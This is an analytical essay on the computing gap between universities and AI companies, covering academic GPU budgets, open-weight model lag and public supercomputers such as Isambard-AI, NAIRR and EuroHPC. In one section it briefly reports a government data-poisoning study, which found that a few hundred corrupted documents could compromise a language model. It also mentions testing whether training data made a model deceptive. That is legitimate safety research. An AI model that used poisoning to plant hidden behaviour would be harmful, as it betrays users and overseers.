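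Test scores can make convergence look more complete than it is, because they have a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that levels off at 80 percent because no model in their data scored higher. Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step task 82 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes it 12 percent of the time.

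The argument also assumes that everyone will keep predicting the same kind of text. Developers now train models on text that other models wrote and through trial and error on tasks, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for these methods. A company with more compute can move to a harder goal once everyone can reach the old one. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

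Another weak assumption is that small developers benefit from better methods as much as large ones do. In later experiments, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the most important savings grow with scale, which gives the largest developer an advantage that the formula leaves out.

The historical data are mixed. *Meek Models* found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When it compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, though the data were too sparse to be sure.

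Newer figures partly support the argument for developers with mid-sized budgets. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147 and used about 86 times as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's speculative estimate. But the leading models of spring 2026 scored up to 159, and even Kimi K2.5 took far more compute than a university group could afford.

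### What university chips can train

The best measurements of what academics can train are from 2024. In April of that year, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). They recruited respondents through colleagues, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so the sample may not represent the field. Most respondents could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped ones could use them for weeks. Only 10 percent had access to H100s.

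Eighty-five percent of respondents had no budget for renting cloud chips. Owning was much cheaper for a university that would keep its chips busy. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one at Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The rise in rents in 2026 will therefore have hurt groups like these less than startups, but only if their universities had already bought enough chips. Respondents complained of waiting two or three days for a turn, and 41 percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines.

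Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long university hardware would take to repeat the training of well-known models. They ran a few steps of each training run and extrapolated to the whole. The table shows their results for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the training data as well as the parameters. Each of the three machines has eight chips, and the prices are from 2024.

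| Model size, in parameters | RTX 3090s, about $21,000 | A100s, about $160,000 | H100s, about $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1 billion | 30 days | 9 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 177 days | 35 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,250 days | 77 days | 32 days |

The original developers trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia in three days on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues could repeat this in 18 days on four A100 GPUs, using less than half the GPU-days. Much of the saving came from software, since the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days with standard settings. For each setup, the researchers tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, such as splitting a model's data among the GPUs or recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The best combination was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median one, so a group that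 doesn't test its settings can easily waste half its hardware's capacity.

The paper's title refers to the choice between money and time. Four H100s cost $130,000 and could train the 1-billion-parameter model in eight days, while two gaming cards in a $4,000 computer would take 108 days. But even the four A100s could perform at most 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 18 days, less than 1/200,000 of the compute used to train Grok 3.

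Such runs are still useful for working out why a method succeeds. When OpenAI released CLIP, which learns to match images with text, researchers credited its success largely to its unusual training objective. About three years after the release, more controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on one approach too early because few groups could afford to train alternatives. Cheaper computing would shorten delays like this, but it would not bring any university closer to the frontier.

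### Research on a few GPUs

Some university methods have spread to the largest companies after tests on very few chips. Training AlexNet took less than a week on two gaming cards. FlashAttention, which a Stanford-led team published in 2022, speeds up the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. It divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory. The team trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in about a week on eight A100s, compared with three weeks using a popular software library. PyTorch, the deep-learning software that began at Facebook, added FlashAttention the following year.

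Another Stanford method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model directly on people's choices between pairs of answers, whereas earlier methods first trained a second model to predict those choices. The Stanford researchers tested it in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and Meta later used it for Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 70 times as large.

All three methods helped in small models. They are a biased sample, because small groups tend to discard methods that help only at large scale. But they show that some important discoveries still need less compute than a company uses in a few minutes.

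Some PhD students have told Tim Dettmers that academic research is meaningless and that they are counting the years until they can join a frontier laboratory. Dettmers (2026) disagrees in *dlab Open Source Week*. He expects university laboratories to produce the most exciting work of the next decade because their resources are limited.

Dettmers's main evidence is what AI agents can now do on a single machine. He asked his group's agent to find a problem in bioinformatics, a subject he knows little about, that was cheap to evaluate and had research from the previous four weeks. Within about two hours, the agent had developed what he calls the best heuristic method in the literature, a rule-based approach that needs no trained model. It had also found faults in the standard evaluation data. The method did not beat the more expensive ones that rely on trained AI models.

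This is impressive for two hours' work, but Dettmers asked for a problem that his hardware could handle. The experiment shows that such problems exist, but it provides little evidence about problems that need thousands of chips. He was also promoting the software his group was about to release, so others had not yet had the chance to repeat the result.

The students have a stronger point about competition than about meaning. Dettmers writes that agents have cut projects from a year to weeks or even days, but companies have the same agents and can afford to run many more of them, so universities gain no advantage over companies, just as with a price cut. He responds that single papers are losing value because they are now easy to produce, so laboratories should publish sets of tools that build on one another. He thinks universities are especially well placed to give such tools away because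 they don't need to earn money from them.

Running agents on a university's own machines would at least avoid the bills that OpenAI's researchers incur. Dettmers's group stores a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.6, at 1.5 bits per parameter instead of 16, and generates 450 tokens a second with it on Apple hardware. He says the group's software can also run a 125-billion-parameter model on one 24-gigabyte graphics card. A model that size takes up about 23 gigabytes at 1.5 bits per parameter, compared with 250 at 16 bits. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a 24-gigabyte card at $1,300.

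### Downloading what companies have trained

All of these local systems start from open-weight models, which companies paid to train. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

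The lag of open-weight models changes quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three months. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag reached almost 10 months in December 2024 before shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months.

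The measured lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle new problems, because a developer can tune a model to a public test, even by accident. Using the same tests for every year is also a problem, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. SemiAnalysis instead compares models on the benchmarks that defined the state of the art in each period. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

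Even ten months is much less than the years a university would need to train a comparable model itself. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues compared models' accuracy and cost on difficult science questions in November 2025. They found that open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and middle prices, while closed models had the lowest error rates. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

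Downloading a model, instead of using it over the internet, lets university researchers examine its internal calculations, train it further on their own data, compress it, or remove a part to see what breaks. They can also keep an exact copy, so that another group can repeat an experiment after the company has moved on to a newer version.

The largest open-weight models still need more memory than most university machines have. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a machine with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. Groups without access to a larger cluster have to compress the model heavily, which may change the behaviour they want to study, or pay someone else to run it.

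Universities also depend on companies' reasons for releasing models. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the model's parameters lets other organisations run it on their own chips, and Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes this as a way to spread the model beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. Moonshot could lose this reason to publish if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

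Researchers cannot learn from a downloaded model how a different training process would have turned out. To find out whether a certain kind of data made a model deceptive, for example, they would ideally train it again without that data and compare the two models. Further training can add data to a finished model, but it cannot reliably undo the effect of earlier training. Retraining also requires the original data, and Khandelwal and colleagues name Pythia and OLMo as two of the very few projects that have fully released both data and models.

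Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating that run would take about 4 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, which would cost about $9.5 million at the March 2026 price for one-year contracts. Four A100s would take about 370 years. If costs fell 4.47-fold a year, a group with $100,000 could afford to repeat the run after about three years. Training a second version for comparison would double the cost.

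## Whether public computing can change the division

Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, could repeat the training run for Kimi K2.5 in about a month if its 4,000 users stopped work for that time. Public machines like this are the most commonly proposed remedy for the gap in computing power between universities and companies. They can give a few university projects more computing than an ordinary grant would buy, but today's machines are too small to change universities' share of the world's computing power much.

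### How researchers get time

Usually a government pays for a computer, a university or national laboratory runs it, and researchers apply for free hours on it. In Britain, a committee at UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, decides who gets time on Isambard-AI. The committee ranks applications by quality and checks them against government priorities, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). About three-quarters of the time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small and medium-sized ones.

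The table shows the size of British awards, as given in the government guide *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and in a call for science projects in Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity*. The last column uses April's price for a one-year H100 contract, $2.40 an hour.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to $24,000 |
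| Rapid Access, for smaller companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to $48,000 |
| Innovator, for larger projects (closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | $120,000–360,000 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1,000,000 | 6 months | $480,000–2.4 million |

A million hours on H100 GPUs running at 40 percent of their top speed comes to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost five times the training compute of GPT-3. The AI for Science awards include no money, so a group still needs a grant to pay salaries.

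European companies can get more than this by applying to EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. Industrial AI projects can use up to 30 percent of EuroHPC's share of the machines' time, free of charge for small firms, according to the industry association Adra (2025). According to *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, a company can get up to 2.4 million GPU-hours, while the route for AI in science and EU-funded projects offers 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. If each node, or server, has four GPUs, the largest company award is almost seven times the largest on that route. Scientists can also apply through EuroHPC's older routes for general supercomputing.

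These machines need staff to keep them running and help people use them. The Bristol centre grew from nothing to about 35 staff in two years, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. At Cambridge, a team worked for 18 months to bring in Zenith, a new machine with AMD chips. Code written for Nvidia GPUs generally runs on it unchanged, but one common tool for starting PyTorch jobs works on only one server at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Users who need that tool on several servers have to ask for help. Poor settings can waste half a machine's capacity, so a few good support staff may add as much usable capacity as many extra chips.

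### The main programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. According to GovExec (2026), it mostly connects researchers with resources that others own, and its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports that the pilot supported more than 800 research projects.

In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on a budget of $35 million over five years. Bruch (2026) explains in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that they will build a single national portal, coordinate the partners and train users. The money pays for operations and coordination, not for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial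 Intelligence Research Resource*. The centre may therefore make existing computers easier to use without adding more.

Britain bought two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, in the first stage of its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which cost £250 million. Both opened as a national service in July 2025, Isambard-AI with 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn with 1,024 Intel chips, and neither had grown by April 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Zenith, which cost £36 million, has since replaced Dawn. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the AIRR 20 times as large by 2030.

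EuroHPC oversees 19 AI factories, which combine supercomputers with training and technical advice. The EU and participating countries have committed more than €2.6 billion to them and their smaller partner sites, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Up to seven gigafactories will follow, four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. Companies will own and run them, and governments will buy computing time.

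The planned investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is about €30 billion, a third of it public. But according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states are expected to match it. The rest depends on the next EU budget. In November, EuroHPC extended one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 so that governments could finish approving their contributions. Since the sites have 18 months to start operating after selection, few researchers are likely to use them before late 2028.

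Some public machines serve a single field. Sunrise, a £45 million computer that Cambridge developed with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, is only for researchers working on nuclear fusion.

### The programmes on one scale

Chips from different makers and years can be compared by their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (16-bit top speed of each chip ÷ 989 trillion FLOP per second)

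Isambard-AI's chips each count as one H100 because they have the same top speed. Dawn's Intel chips count as 0.85 each, Zenith's AMD chips as about 2.5 and Nvidia's B200 as 2.25.

Zenith's chip count is inferred from TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which lists a new Cambridge machine with the same AMD chips and 156,672 cores. A server with eight of these GPUs has 2,176 cores by TOP500's count, which gives 72 servers and 576 GPUs. The estimate for Sunrise assumes that it cost as much per unit of computing as Zenith. The Texas centre announced that its next machine, Horizon, would have about 4,000 Blackwell chips, which the table counts as B200s.

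| System | Chips | H100 equivalents | Compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Dawn, now replaced | 1,024 | 870 | 0.05% |
| Zenith | About 576 | 1,500 | 0.1% |
| Sunrise | Unknown | 1,800 | 0.1% |
| Horizon, Texas | About 4,000 | 9,000 | 0.5% |
| JUPITER, Germany, the largest EuroHPC machine | About 24,000 | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| AIRR in 2030, if 20 times its size at launch | Unknown | 126,000 | 7% |
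| Seven gigafactories at minimum size, with B200s | 600,000 | 1.35 million | 79% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Unknown | 1.7 million | 100% |

NAIRR as a whole is missing because its partners contribute time on many different computers, and NSF's announcement gives no total. Horizon and JUPITER also run scientific simulations, so AI researchers get only part of their capacity.

By this measure, Zenith is only 1.7 times as powerful as Dawn, although official announcements describe a sixfold increase. The difference may come from comparing Zenith's 4-bit speed with Dawn's 16-bit speed, which would make Zenith nearly seven times as fast. The listed machine could also be only part of Zenith.

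The gap per researcher is similar. Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 percent of capacity, so its 4,000 users share about 4,900 busy chips, or 1.2 each. It supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, which works out at five chips per project. If OpenAI uses two-thirds of its computing power for training and experiments, and as many as 5,000 people share it, each has about 230 H100 equivalents, more than 180 times an Isambard-AI user's share.

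### What the machines have made possible

Independent scrutiny of AI companies most clearly needs large public machines, because some of it requires repeated training runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used Isambard-AI for such work. In one project with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it deliberately corrupted a language model's training data and found that a few hundred documents were enough to compromise a model, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Another project examined how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's later behaviour.

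However, a government institute led this work, and an AI company took part in the first project. The two projects are good evidence that public computers help safety research, but weaker evidence that universities are using them to check companies' claims.

Other projects cover subjects that companies have little reason to study. A team led by University College London has trained models for Welsh, Scots Gaelic and Cornish, which the large international models often handle badly. Researchers in Bristol use cameras to spot illness in dairy cattle, which instinctively hide it. It is less clear that projects on cancer vaccines and Alzheimer's tests needed public computing, because successful products could earn a lot of money and a company might have paid for the computing.

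Olson reports that in a May 2026 survey, 87 percent of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. People who receive something free have a reason to say they need it, but the answer is believable for many of these users because most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no budget for cloud chips.

Public machines also let thousands of researchers learn to use a large cluster, which few university departments could have taught them before. Before Isambard-AI, British universities may have been unable to train a large language model from scratch. The centre's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, says nobody in Britain could, but London's DeepMind had built one, Chinchilla, by 2022. Many of the researchers will take their new skills to companies, as most new AI PhDs do, so teaching them on public machines may help companies as much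 as universities.

### Too small, and soon out of date

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX alone gives it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. Britain's promised 20-fold expansion of the AIRR between mid-2025 and the end of 2030 will not close this gap. It amounts to growth of about 1.7-fold a year. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year over the same period, the AIRR's share will fall by almost nine-tenths.

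The gigafactories would come closer, but they may start much smaller than the table suggests. The four medium-sized sites need to start with only as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and would triple that number later, according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. Even if OpenAI's computing power only doubled each year, it would reach almost 10 million H100 equivalents by mid-2028, before the sites are likely to be running.

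A public programme may not need to match a company's total computing if it concentrates its hours on a few projects. At 90 percent use, Isambard-AI provides about 43 million GPU-hours a year, enough for ten training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's or for 4,300 Gateway awards. Ten large runs would let researchers change one part of a modern model's training and see the effect, but almost everyone else would lose access. Concentrating the hours therefore suits research on how large models learn, while spreading them widely is better for training people. Britain compromises between the two by offering different routes to access.

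Public computers also fall behind newer ones quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking in a year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Cambridge launched Dawn's replacement within about a year of Dawn opening as a national service. Old chips stay as fast as they were, but at the recent pace of improvement, new chips will match that speed for about a seventh of the price after five years. A government that wants to keep up has to buy new machines regularly.

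A government could instead buy cloud time, so that the chips' owner bears the risk of their becoming outdated. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million, or about $300 million. Spread over five years at 90 percent use, that comes to $1.40 per GPU-hour. Electricity might add 50 cents and staff another 10, for a total of about $2. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost less than that before the 2026 shortage and more during it. Britain is now trying both owning and renting. In July 2026 it added a call for cloud access to the government page *AI Research Resource* (2026).

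### Who gets the money

Isambard-AI's chips, at about £25,000 each, account for roughly £136 million of its £225 million cost, and that money goes to Nvidia and its suppliers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that some kinds of public computing risk merely subsidising companies that already dominate the market. It recommends keeping lobbyists away from public computing strategies, using purchases to support a wider industrial policy, and considering conditions on who can use the machines.

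This is a minor problem for the existing machines. The British purchase hardly affected Nvidia's position, because worldwide spending on AI chips is far larger. The problem matters more for the gigafactories, whose 600,000 chips would cost about €17 billion at the same price, more than half the planned investment.

Governments can reduce their dependence on a single chip seller. Zenith uses AMD chips partly for this reason, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. All three companies are American, so Europe may get a better price but would still depend on American suppliers. Part of the gigafactories' spending may also go to European start-ups.

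### What the British evaluation shows

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the AIRR's set-up and first months of operation in a report the government published in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Most users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. These are users' own judgements of a programme that gave them free computing. A companion report's central estimate is that public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1, but that estimate covers more British investments than these two machines.

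The evaluation found that capacity met demand during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to approach that capacity. The University of Bristol, however, says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, and some applicants have asked for ten times the hours available. These accounts can both be true, because use grew quickly after the opening, and a new machine may have spare time even while a particular call attracts too many applications.

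Oversubscription is weak evidence of how much computing researchers need, because the hours are free. A fee would shorten the queue, but McIntosh-Smith argues that it would push out some socially valuable projects. Any new machine may fill up quickly. The government's *Compute Evidence Annex* forecasts that public-sector demand could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. If chips do twice as much per unit of electricity by then, 0.2 gigawatts would support 40 times as much computing, and the promised 20-fold expansion would provide only half of that.

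A second forecast, by the consultancy Technopolis, is hard to believe as reported. It puts current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, which would require about four million H100s running all year, or a fifth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15 percent of demand. At 33 billion hours, meeting that share would require some 570,000 H100s, while the AIRR has the equivalent of about 7,000. The 15 percent may instead reflect how survey respondents divide their use, and Technopolis notes that users of national facilities were probably overrepresented among them.

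Researchers who only need a model's answers don't have to wait for public chips if governments or universities can negotiate access to company models. NAIRR includes companies among its partners, and OpenAI has offered free access to 100,000 researchers. Such access is cheaper than building a cluster and gives academics newer models than they could train. But researchers can lose it. In June 2026, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, and a British researcher who depended on them would have had to stop or switch models. Access to company models also doesn't allow experiments on training like the AI Security Institute's in Bristol.
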